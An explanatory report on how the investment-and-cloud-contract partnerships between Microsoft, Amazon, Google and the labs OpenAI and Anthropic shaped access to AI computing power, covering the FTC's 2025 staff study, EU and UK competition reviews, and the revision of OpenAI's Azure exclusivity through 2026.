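# How frontier AI labs' partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google shape access to computing power

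## How the first deals exchanged money for computing power, 2019 to early 2025

Training and running an advanced AI model takes a great deal of computing power, and most developers of the leading models do not own the computers they use. Since 2019, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have obtained much of their computing power through partnerships with the largest cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. In each partnership, the cloud company invests in the AI developer, and the developer agrees to buy computing services from it. Microsoft made the first such agreement with OpenAI in 2019, and Google and Amazon made theirs with Anthropic in 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, counted more than $20 billion of investment in the three partnerships by January 2025.

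*Compute* means the chips, servers and electricity that train and run AI models. A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable models, here OpenAI or Anthropic. *Hyperscalers* are the largest cloud companies, here Amazon (whose cloud business is AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud).

### Why the labs turned to the cloud companies

A lab has to train a model on thousands of specialized chips working in parallel before it can sell access to it, so it pays for compute long before the model earns anything. Answering customers' requests, which engineers call inference, takes more chips. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. His remark appears in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025),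 a staff report that is the fullest public account of the three partnerships' terms.

In 2019 OpenAI was a research group with almost nothing to sell. When it announced the Microsoft deal, it explained that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power" (OpenAI, 2019). The obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, but OpenAI thought that would change its focus, so it chose to license some of its technology instead. It later built products, but they did not cover its costs. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter article that draws on press reports of the audited accounts, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, about half of which it paid to Microsoft.

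The hyperscalers had the machines because businesses of every kind already rented servers from them, and they had the cash to build more. In the second quarter of 2024, Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion, nearly all of it for cloud and AI, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13 billion. Microsoft's spending that quarter exceeded the total it had promised OpenAI in five years. An AI data center also needs fast networking between the chips, heavy cooling and a large power supply, which a young company cannot put together quickly.

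Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures measure ownership, so a chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon counts as Amazon's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the compute they use. Use is more spread out than ownership. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at around 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Because the labs rent so much of their compute from a few large owners, the rental terms matter a good deal.

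Besides money, the labs wanted guaranteed computing capacity and access to the hyperscalers' business customers. In 2023 some AI developers waited months for servers with AI chips, so guaranteed capacity was valuable at almost any price. FTC staff found that the partner labs also got discounts significantly larger than some of the advertised ones, though staff could not tell how these compared with what other big customers negotiate in private. Sales to customers through cloud marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

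The most obvious gain for the hyperscalers was a very large customer. They also got models to sell and an early view of what AI data centers would need. Executives at one company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" by developing their own models as well as investing in their partner. At least one hyperscaler wanted to make sure that a major lab wasn't training its models only on a competitor's chips.

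### How a compute-for-equity deal works

A compute-for-equity deal combines an investment with a cloud contract. The hyperscaler provides cash, or credits that the lab can spend only on the hyperscaler's cloud, and receives shares, a right to part of the lab's future profits, or a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares under agreed conditions. The lab promises to spend a set sum on the investor's servers, usually over several years. If this is a minimum commitment, the lab owes the full sum even if it uses less capacity.

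The hyperscaler also gains the right to sell the lab's models. It lists them in a catalog on its cloud (Bedrock at Amazon, Vertex AI at Google), where a business that already rents servers can add a chatbot or a coding assistant without signing up with the lab. FTC staff found that in at least one of the three partnerships, these rights also kept the lab from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud.

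In a hypothetical example, a cloud company invests $100 in a lab, and the lab commits to buy $80 of computing from it over two years. Supplying that computing costs the cloud company $50 in chips, electricity and staff. Over the same two years, the lab sells $40 of AI services to its own customers. For simplicity, the lab has no other costs.

| Event | Cloud company's books | Lab's books |
|---|---|---|
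| The investment | $100 investment, an asset and not a cost | $100 of new capital (or debt, if it is a note), not revenue |
| The lab uses the computing | $80 revenue, $50 cost | $80 cost |
| The lab sells its services | Nothing | $40 revenue |
| Position after two years | $30 profit, and a stake still carried at $100 | $40 loss, $60 of cash left |

The cloud company has paid out $150 and taken in $80, so it has spent a net $70 on a stake that it carries at $100. It also reports $80 of sales that its own investment could have funded in full. FTC staff call this circular spending and regard it as one way for a hyperscaler to limit its potential losses.

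How good a bargain this is depends on whether anyone else wanted the servers. If they would have stood idle, the cloud company did get its stake at a discount. If another customer would have paid the same $80, the company gave up that sale to serve the lab, and the stake cost it the full $100. The second case was often more realistic in 2023, when customers were queuing for AI servers. The hyperscalers seem to have thought about the downside in similar terms. One noted internally that it could resell the hardware to others, or use it itself, if its partner ran out of money.

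Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* explain that AWS mostly books revenue when the customer uses the service, or evenly over the term if the customer has bought a fixed quantity, rather than when the customer signs the contract. Until the revenue is booked, the commitment counts as backlog, meaning contracted sales that the cloud company has not yet delivered. The cloud company accounts for its stake in the lab separately. If it invested $100 and a new investor later buys in at twice the original price, it can raise the recorded value of its stake to $200 and book a $100 gain, though it has received no cash. Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic this way in the third quarter of 2025, as non-operating income, outside the results of AWS.

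One hyperscaler has publicly denied that its investment and its cloud contract were linked, saying that one team decided on the investment and another negotiated the contract. Documents that several of the companies gave the FTC suggest that the two were linked, and one company listed the large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Separate teams may well have done the negotiating, but it is hard to believe that either was unaware of the other's contract.

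### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2024

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft announced an "exclusive computing partnership" with OpenAI (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and the two companies would jointly develop new AI supercomputing technology for Azure. Azure became OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for bringing its technology to market. The deal narrowed OpenAI's choice of cloud providers, because it had used Azure since 2016 but had also worked with Google's cloud, as GeekWire noted at the time.

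Bass (2019), in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*, summed up what Microsoft got from the deal as "a prominent cloud-computing customer". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the New York Times that much of the money would ultimately return to Microsoft, according to a short web summary titled *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*.

OpenAI also benefited from exclusivity. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built with OpenAI and for OpenAI's use alone, and ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed in the world. For access to computing power, keeping such a large machine from other customers matters as much as OpenAI's duty to buy from Azure, which kept OpenAI from using other clouds.

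Microsoft invested again in 2021 and in January 2023. It did not disclose the amounts when it announced the 2023 investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft's total was $13 billion by September 2024, so the reported figure would leave about $2 billion for 2021. In October 2024 Microsoft reportedly added $750 million as one of several investors in a $6.6 billion funding round, which brings the total usually cited to $13.75 billion.

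The FTC table lists $13.75 billion as the amount Microsoft invested in OpenAI, but that total mixes commitments with payments. Most of it comes from a quarterly report in which Microsoft described "total funding commitments of $13 billion". A commitment can take years to pay out, and a lab can buy chips only with money it has received. OpenAI also committed to spend on Azure, but press reports give the amount only as "billions".

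Microsoft received a claim on the profits of OpenAI's commercial arm instead of ordinary shares. OpenAI capped what investors in that arm could earn, and Microsoft's cap was reportedly $92 billion. At the start of 2025, FTC staff knew of no public statement of exactly what Microsoft owned. The partnership reportedly also included a share of revenue, which can be paid even when a company makes no profit. The staff confirmed from internal documents that several of the partnerships shared revenue, but did not publish the percentages.

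The license to OpenAI's technology may have been worth more to Microsoft than either. When the two companies later revised their agreement, OpenAI (2025) described Microsoft's "exclusive IP rights" as continuing from before. In November 2023, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Nadella said Microsoft could carry on the work alone if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The license strengthened Microsoft's position as OpenAI's supplier of computing power, because both companies knew that Microsoft could survive OpenAI's failure.

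Microsoft had comparatively little formal say in how OpenAI was run. It held an observer seat on the board, which let it attend meetings but not vote, and gave the seat up in July 2024 as competition authorities took an interest. Before that, Reid Hoffman, an investor and LinkedIn co-founder, had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

In January 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reaffirmed that OpenAI would use only Azure, and specified that Azure would run all of its research, its products and its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. That obligation ended in January 2025. It was replaced by a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to supply new capacity and ended in October 2025.

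### Amazon, Google and Anthropic, 2023 to early 2025

Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies, Google and Amazon. Google invested $550 million in early 2023. That September, Amazon announced a partnership that included an investment of up to $4 billion, and in October Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon promised another $4 billion in November 2024.

Amazon invested in Anthropic by buying convertible notes in instalments. Convertible notes postpone the question of what a fast-growing company is worth. Until they convert, the holder is a lender, whose claim ranks ahead of the shareholders' and who normally has no vote. Amazon bought $1.3 billion of notes in the second quarter of 2025 and planned to buy another $1.4 billion in the fourth, according to a summary of its quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2025). If both purchases are part of its $8 billion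 investment, as the dates in Cape Fear Advisors' account of Amazon's filings suggest, then Amazon had paid at most about $5.3 billion by the end of 2024, less than the full $8 billion reported in headlines since November.

Google's total investment in Anthropic by early 2025 is less clear. It was either $3 billion or about $3.5 billion, depending on whether the first $550 million counts separately. The FTC adds that $550 million to the second investment of 2023, treating "up to $2 billion" as the full amount, to reach $2.55 billion. ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic* gives $2 billion for 2023 and a further $1 billion agreed in January 2025. Amazon and Google both promised far more in 2026.

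In return for these investments, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, according to press reports from late 2023. If those figures are right, it agreed to spend at least as much with each company as that company had so far agreed to invest. The spending was spread over time, and Anthropic could expect to cover part of it from its own sales. Even so, little of the invested money was likely to buy computing power from other providers.

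Neither deal bound Anthropic to a single cloud. Anthropic named AWS its "primary" cloud provider in 2023 and its "primary training partner" in November 2024. This made AWS its main supplier, but Anthropic could still buy from others, as it did from Google. The label also had marketing value, and in at least one partnership the partners bargained over how they would use each other's names.

Anthropic was also tied to its investors through their chips. Amazon designs Trainium and Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), both alternatives to the AI chips of Nvidia, the dominant supplier. In this period, customers could not buy either chip for their own data centers and had to rent it from the company that designed it. Anthropic agreed to train and run future models on Trainium and Inferentia, a related Amazon chip, and its engineers worked on later generations with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's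 chip design unit. In its results for the end of 2024, Amazon described Project Rainier, a cluster for Anthropic with hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips. A year later, Amazon reported that the cluster had more than 500,000 chips and that Anthropic was training Claude on it.

A lab that can use three makes of chip depends less on Nvidia and can move some work to whichever cloud has spare capacity. But software written for one make does not necessarily run on another, so the more engineering a lab does for Amazon's Trainium chips, the harder it becomes to leave AWS.

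Both investors accepted stakes without votes. Amazon owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic by mid-2026, according to outside estimates reported by Fortune (2026). The notes that Amazon has converted became non-voting preferred stock. Anthropic has kept to this pattern in preparing to list its shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock with no voting rights, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Holders of such stock cannot elect directors, but a company that supplies most of a lab's servers can still influence the lab.

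The table compares the partnerships as they stood at the end of 2024, before Google's further $1 billion and before Azure lost its exclusivity.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $13 billion committed, plus a reported $0.75 billion | $8 billion agreed, at most about $5.3 billion of it paid | $0.55 billion, plus up to $2 billion agreed |
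| Lab's cloud commitment | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, before the second investment | At least $3 billion |
| Form of stake | Share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion | Notes convertible into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |
| Exclusivity | Azure was the only cloud provider | AWS was "primary", others allowed | Not exclusive |
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia's; OpenAI also helped test Microsoft's Maia | Trainium and Inferentia, alongside Nvidia's | TPUs, alongside Nvidia's |

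OpenAI was more tightly bound to its supplier than Anthropic was. If Azure ran short of servers, OpenAI had no right to get them from Google or Amazon, while Anthropic could make two suppliers compete for its business. But Anthropic's second supplier was also a hyperscaler, and all three investors were developing their own AI models, so each lab was renting its most important input from a part-owner that was also, to some degree, a competitor.

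## What the US Federal Trade Commission found, and what regulators did next

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over their partnership contracts and internal documents about the deals. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. Its staff published their findings on January 17, 2025.

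### What the study could establish

Each company had to supply every agreement with its partner, including side letters, and explain why it had made the deal. It also had to describe its influence over the partner's prices, product launches and hiring, and produce any analysis written for senior managers about the deal's effect on competition. The request most relevant to compute access covered documents since January 2022 on exclusivity and on each company's willingness or ability to supply cloud services to others. The companies sent their answers through September 2024.

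Documents like these are good evidence of what the companies agreed and what their executives expected, but much weaker evidence of what happened to everyone else. The FTC sent no orders to start-ups, universities or rival cloud companies, and its staff wrote that judging the effect on competition would require facts from outside the study. The staff offered no formal legal or economic analysis and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

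Staff also had to protect trade secrets. They redacted the size of the discounts, the revenue shares and the names of the people they quoted, and they usually attributed a term to "at least one" partnership. Readers often cannot tell whether a clause bound OpenAI or Anthropic, which matters because OpenAI was tied much more tightly to its supplier.

### The terms that staff disclosed

The press had already reported most of the sums the companies invested and the labs promised to spend in return. The documents added detail about shares, revenue and control. The hyperscalers held significant equity and rights to revenue. At least one company had recognized that a hyperscaler might buy its partner, though some of the others were less receptive to the idea. At least one partnership let the hyperscaler's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the hyperscaler advance notice of important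 decisions. The hyperscalers used these rights to varying degrees.

One hyperscaler listed the kinds of equal treatment it had sought from its partner, chiefly getting new models and updates without delay. It also wanted parity on features, prices, marketing and the commissions of the lab's salespeople, who will steer customers to the channel that earns them more. More than one partnership restricted the lab's ability to share the deal's benefits with other cloud companies.

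The FTC found that the labs' discounts on compute were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but it is hard to tell from this whether they were unusual. Published figures ranged from 6%, which an industry guide called reasonable for a customer committing $1 million a year to AWS, to about 56% for three-year rentals of some of Google's AI servers. A discount well above 6% could still be ordinary for a customer spending billions.

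### Access to compute and talent

Staff were concerned that a hyperscaler with a stake in one lab might limit the compute it sells to that lab's competitors. This would be foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of an input they need.

Whether foreclosure pays depends on how much profit the supplier gives up. In the earlier hypothetical example, computing that sells for $80 costs the cloud company $50 to supply, leaving a profit of $30. Suppose the company owns 15% of a lab and refuses to sell that computing to the lab's competitor. It loses the $30, so refusing pays only if the lab's value rises by more than $200 as a result. When servers are scarce, though, another customer will take them at the same price, so the company loses nothing by refusing and profits from any increase in the lab's value.

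Microsoft, Amazon and Google had a motive to limit rivals' access to computing power even without the partnerships. All three develop their own models and keep all the profit from them, so they gain more by holding back those models' competitors than by protecting a lab in which they own a minority stake.

Staff thought exclusivity might also make compute harder to find for both partner labs and other developers. If a lab has to buy from one cloud company, the others lose a very large customer whose spending could have paid for new data centers.

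Most of the evidence comes from the 2023 shortage. One hyperscaler wrote internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" (GPUs are the most common AI chips), and that steep discounts were encouraging them to hoard. According to another document from 2023, a hyperscaler could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed short bursts of capacity but could not sign long contracts. One developer told reporters that year that no one could get AI servers without an existing contract or paying in advance.

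These documents show that customers with large, long commitments got served first, and the partner labs were such customers. No passage that staff quoted shows a hyperscaler turning a developer away to protect its partner, although the FTC asked specifically in its orders about willingness to supply others. The remark about hoarding may be the most troubling part, because hoarding doesn't require a plan to exclude anyone. A lab that gets capacity cheaply has less reason to release what it isn't using.

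A general shortage of computing power explains much of the rest. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was short of AI capacity, and in October Amazon said that nearly everyone had less capacity than they could sell. That month The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

None of this shows that the partnerships caused start-ups or universities to go without capacity, or to pay more for it, in 2025 or 2026. Even in January 2025, FTC staff did not know whether the hyperscaler that had been unable to serve start-ups could now do so. Properly testing the partnerships' effect would require comparing prices and waiting times for similar customers, including some competitors of the partner labs, and the FTC published no such comparison. Epoch AI estimates that five companies' share of the world's AI compute rose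 to 71% by the end of 2025. This suggests that developers had fewer independent suppliers, but it is not evidence that any supplier refused them.

The best reply to the concern is that the partnerships financed new competitors to the hyperscalers' own models. After the UK's merger decision on Amazon's investment in Anthropic, an Amazon spokesperson said "we're helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. This argument is strong for OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither could have paid for its compute from sales, but weaker for other developers. One company in the FTC study believed that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that a partnership with a hyperscaler was an important way to stay ahead. If that is right, a developer without such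 a partner starts at a disadvantage even if no one refuses to sell to it.

The evidence on talent is thinner. Staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate scarce AI engineers in a few firms, but their main examples were other deals, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI for senior AI jobs in 2024. The investments in OpenAI and Anthropic may have drawn engineers away from the hyperscalers by giving them two other well-funded employers.

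### Switching costs

Leaving a cloud company can be expensive because of the contract, the technology or both. Anthropic's 2023 commitment of $4 billion to AWS reportedly ran over five years, or $800 million a year on average. A commitment of that size restricts a fast-growing lab less than it appears to. Amodei's forecast implied that by 2025 or 2026, training a single model would cost more than the entire commitment. The burden would be much heavier for a lab whose growth stalled, because it would still owe the money.

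Staff also thought labs might accept longer commitments than they otherwise would, because the commitments came with investment and scarce servers. Staff could not tell whether a lab could have obtained the money and compute without the other terms. But the labs had few alternatives, since the hyperscalers were by far their largest source of both.

Staff cited OpenAI's move to Azure as an example of the technical difficulty of switching cloud providers. OpenAI agreed to the move in July 2019, and 17 months later, in December 2020, one of its engineers labeled a change to its public code "move to azure". The label is slight evidence. It suggests that the move was unfinished, but doesn't show how much work it took or how urgently OpenAI pursued it.

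The stronger technical evidence concerns chips. Software written with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, runs only on Nvidia's chips, but a lab can rent those chips from many cloud companies. Neuron, the equivalent platform for Amazon's chips, tied a lab to both the chips and AWS, so leaving meant changing both.

Anthropic, with its two suppliers, is the obvious counterexample, but its case does not answer the concern about OpenAI.

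### Access to sensitive information

The hyperscalers learned a lot about their partners' finances and technology. One tracked the weekly revenue and customer numbers of its partner's own API. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. Some engineers worked inside the partner company, and one of the five companies called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one hyperscaler had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

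A hyperscaler could use this information to copy its partner's products or to decide which ones to compete with. In one internal document, a company described the risk that a hyperscaler would "clone" its partner's research. Hyperscalers can also see from their model catalogs which models customers use, including models from developers that have no partnership.

Much of this sharing has ordinary explanations. An investor normally sees a company's accounts, and a cloud company needs to know what its largest customer will require before it builds a data center. The labs also benefited from technical support and chips designed around their needs. But unlike ordinary investors, the cloud companies also sell competing chatbots. Of the three concerns, this one has the firmest evidence, since FTC staff had records of the information changing hands, though they lacked evidence of harm. The FTC did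 not settle how the cloud companies share information among their cloud, investment and model-building teams.

The information is also relevant to who controls compute. One hyperscaler called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI would need from data centers, while smaller cloud companies had to guess what those needs would be.

### Where the commissioners disagreed

All five commissioners voted to release the report, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak objected to its Section 5, which sets out the three concerns. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication because Congress, state officials and the public deserved to understand how the deals worked. He considered Section 5 speculation, drawn from a quick study of only three partnerships, and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous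 skepticism". He noted that staff had treated an analysis of the effects on competition as beyond the report's scope.

Ferguson warned against heavy regulation of a young technology, but he also wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to weaken a competitive threat.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak valued the detail about the contracts and shared Ferguson's objections to Section 5. She suggested that a future inquiry might examine whether agreements between these companies include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

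Their criticism of Section 5 is fair to its predictions, nearly all of which are qualified with "might" or "could", but less fair to the section as a whole, which also contains the internal documents about hoarding and start-ups. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, went further than her staff. She said in the FTC's press release that the report showed how such partnerships can tie a lab to one supplier, keep start-ups from getting what they need to build AI, and expose confidential information. Her staff had presented all of these as possibilities to watch.

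Ferguson succeeded Khan as chair three days after the report came out. That August, the law firm Troutman (2025) wrote that the report's significance was uncertain because the new administration's emphasis on AI innovation appeared to be changing the FTC's enforcement priorities.

In 2026 the FTC opened a separate investigation involving OpenAI and Anthropic to examine whether increasingly autonomous AI systems could put consumers at risk, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). In September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed the two labs for records on AI safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

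### Whether the partnerships were mergers

European regulators faced a narrower question, because they can review a merger only if one company gains enough control over another. The partnerships gave the cloud companies a financial interest in the AI labs but few formal powers over them.

The European Commission decided first. On June 28, 2024, its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI (Malay Mail, 2024). She then turned to the EU's rules against abuse of a dominant position, which apply even without a merger. The Commission asked for more information about whether "certain exclusivity clauses could have a negative effect on competitors" (ABC News, *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*). It also planned to question Microsoft's rivals about OpenAI's exclusive use of Azure (Stolton,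 2024, *The EU plans to grill Microsoft rivals about the $13 billion*). Microsoft gave up most of that exclusivity about seven months later.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company less than full control of another. The lowest threshold is "material influence" over the target's commercial policy. The two higher levels are de facto control, which is the practical ability to decide that policy, and outright legal control. The deal must also be large enough in the UK, measured by the target's sales or the two companies' combined share of supply.

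In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), dated September 27, the CMA found that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the size thresholds for merger review. Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed £70 million, and the companies' combined share of supply was below 25%, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, had argued that a minority stake without exclusivity gave Amazon no material influence, but the CMA did not need to decide this.

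The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat, and its agreements to supply compute and sell Anthropic's models were not exclusive. A side letter gave Google the right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA did not learn of the letter until April 2024, when it was looking into Amazon's deal. Google and Anthropic had first signed the letter 18 months earlier.

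Microsoft and OpenAI were the hardest case. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether it had since gained de facto control. OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, then in September 2024 described Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs. The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft could use compute to exert "a high degree of influence". Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. This is more direct evidence of effects on outside companies than anything in the FTC report, though it concerns access to OpenAI's technology rather than to servers.

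Even so, the CMA decided on March 5, 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI had found other investors and pursued deals that did not suit Microsoft, and the changes to its cloud contract that January had made it less dependent on Azure. The CMA also could no longer review the original investment. It had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and the usual four-month deadline had long passed. A partnership that starts small and grows through new contracts can therefore escape review both when it starts and after it has grown.

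Some critics suspected that government pressure to promote economic growth had influenced the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA acknowledged that no clear line separates strong influence from control, so the decision involved judgment. Headlines that it had "cleared" the deal overstated the result, because the CMA wrote that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

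Adshead (2026) reported in *The £1,100 lock-in* that by June 2026 the CMA was investigating Microsoft under a separate power. If the CMA finds that Microsoft has "strategic market status", it can set rules for the company's conduct without having to identify a merger.

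## How OpenAI's tie to Azure was loosened, January 2025 to late 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract three times between January 2025 and April 2026. Press reports described both the first and last rewrites as the end of Microsoft's exclusivity, but each ended different rights.

Microsoft started with a right to supply OpenAI's compute, a right to be the only cloud selling OpenAI's models through the API, and a license to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. The sales right was also partly a right over compute, because every request sent through the API ran on Azure. If an insurer built a claims assistant on an OpenAI model, the supply right affected whose servers trained the model, and the sales right decided whose servers answered the insurer's requests. The license let Microsoft build a competing assistant from the same model.

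### January 2025: the right of first refusal and Stargate

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was replacing its exclusivity over OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now buy capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it, as heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft* explained. Microsoft did not publish detailed terms, such as how long it had to answer or whether it had to match a rival's price.

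A right of first refusal can discourage rivals even if its holder seldom uses it. A rival cloud company has to find a site, secure electricity and work out a price before it can make a serious offer. If Microsoft can then take the contract on the same terms, the rival wins only the projects Microsoft didn't think were worth having, so it may not bother to bid.

Microsoft could have good reasons to decline to build a data center for OpenAI. Suppose a data center costs $100 to build, and a lab promises to pay $40 a year for three years. Ignoring running costs, the cloud company makes $20 if the lab pays in full. If the lab fails after a year and other customers will pay only $10 a year for the remaining two years, the company takes in $60 and loses $40. On average, building is profitable only if the chance of such a failure is below one in three. Microsoft was also short of AI capacity for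 its other customers in 2024, so a data center for OpenAI competed with them for chips and power.

Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. This was probably the easiest work for Microsoft to give up, because a training cluster serves one lab and is harder to rent to someone else than servers that answer customers' requests.

On the same day, OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the investment firm MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Microsoft was a technology partner but not an initial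 shareholder. GeekWire reported that the change to Microsoft's contract had cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and the others.

Bisnow's *OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle Launch $500B JV For AI Infrastructure Investment* reported that Oracle was already building a $3.4 billion campus in Abilene, Texas, that could become Stargate's first investment. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, said ten data centers were under construction there and ten more would follow. The campus showed that OpenAI had an alternative to Azure, though $3.4 billion is less than 1% of Stargate's $500 billion spending goal.

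OpenAI remained closely tied to Azure in other ways. It made a large new Azure commitment, whose size Microsoft did not disclose, and its API stayed exclusive to Azure. Microsoft kept its license and its share of OpenAI's revenue under a contract that ran to 2030.

### October 2025: a larger commitment and the AGI clauses

The right of first refusal lasted nine months. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI announced a deal in which Microsoft gave up the right and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI did not say how many years the purchase covered, so its annual cost is unknown.

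The new agreement also set Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Microsoft supported the change and held roughly 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion. Its share had been 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds diluted it.

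Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host the API, including API products that OpenAI developed with other companies. Software companies that built on the API therefore still sent their requests to Azure, except for US national security customers, who could use the API on any cloud. OpenAI could also run its other products on any cloud, so it could serve ChatGPT from Oracle's machines. The agreement also let OpenAI release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria, so that anyone could download the numbers that make up the trained model.

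Several of these terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Microsoft's exclusive license and its API exclusivity would last only until OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would stop once an independent expert panel verified that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first. But Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI.

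The new panel addressed a conflict of interest. OpenAI could save money and gain customers by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay. The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, which still had to make the declaration before the panel could check it. The clause also made billions of dollars depend on a scientific judgment for which there is no agreed test.

Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and it later invested in Anthropic. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, the agreement limited the computing power it could use to a level well above what the leading models of the time required.

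### Amazon's investment and the dispute over Azure's rights

In November 2025, the month after Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add $100 billion to that contract over eight years and that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026). The expansion included about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. The deal gave OpenAI an alternative to Azure and Nvidia, but it risked the switching costs that had worried FTC staff.

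Amazon promised $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met conditions. These may include a stock market listing or an unspecified AGI milestone, according to The Information's sources, as summarized by Tom's Hardware. GeekWire reported that the investment was part of a $110 billion round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. At that price, the full $50 billion would buy Amazon about 6% of the company.

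Amazon's investment in OpenAI was contractually tied to their commercial deal. Amazon no longer has to invest the remaining $35 billion if the companies end their collaboration agreement, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, which relied on GeekWire's reading of securities filings.

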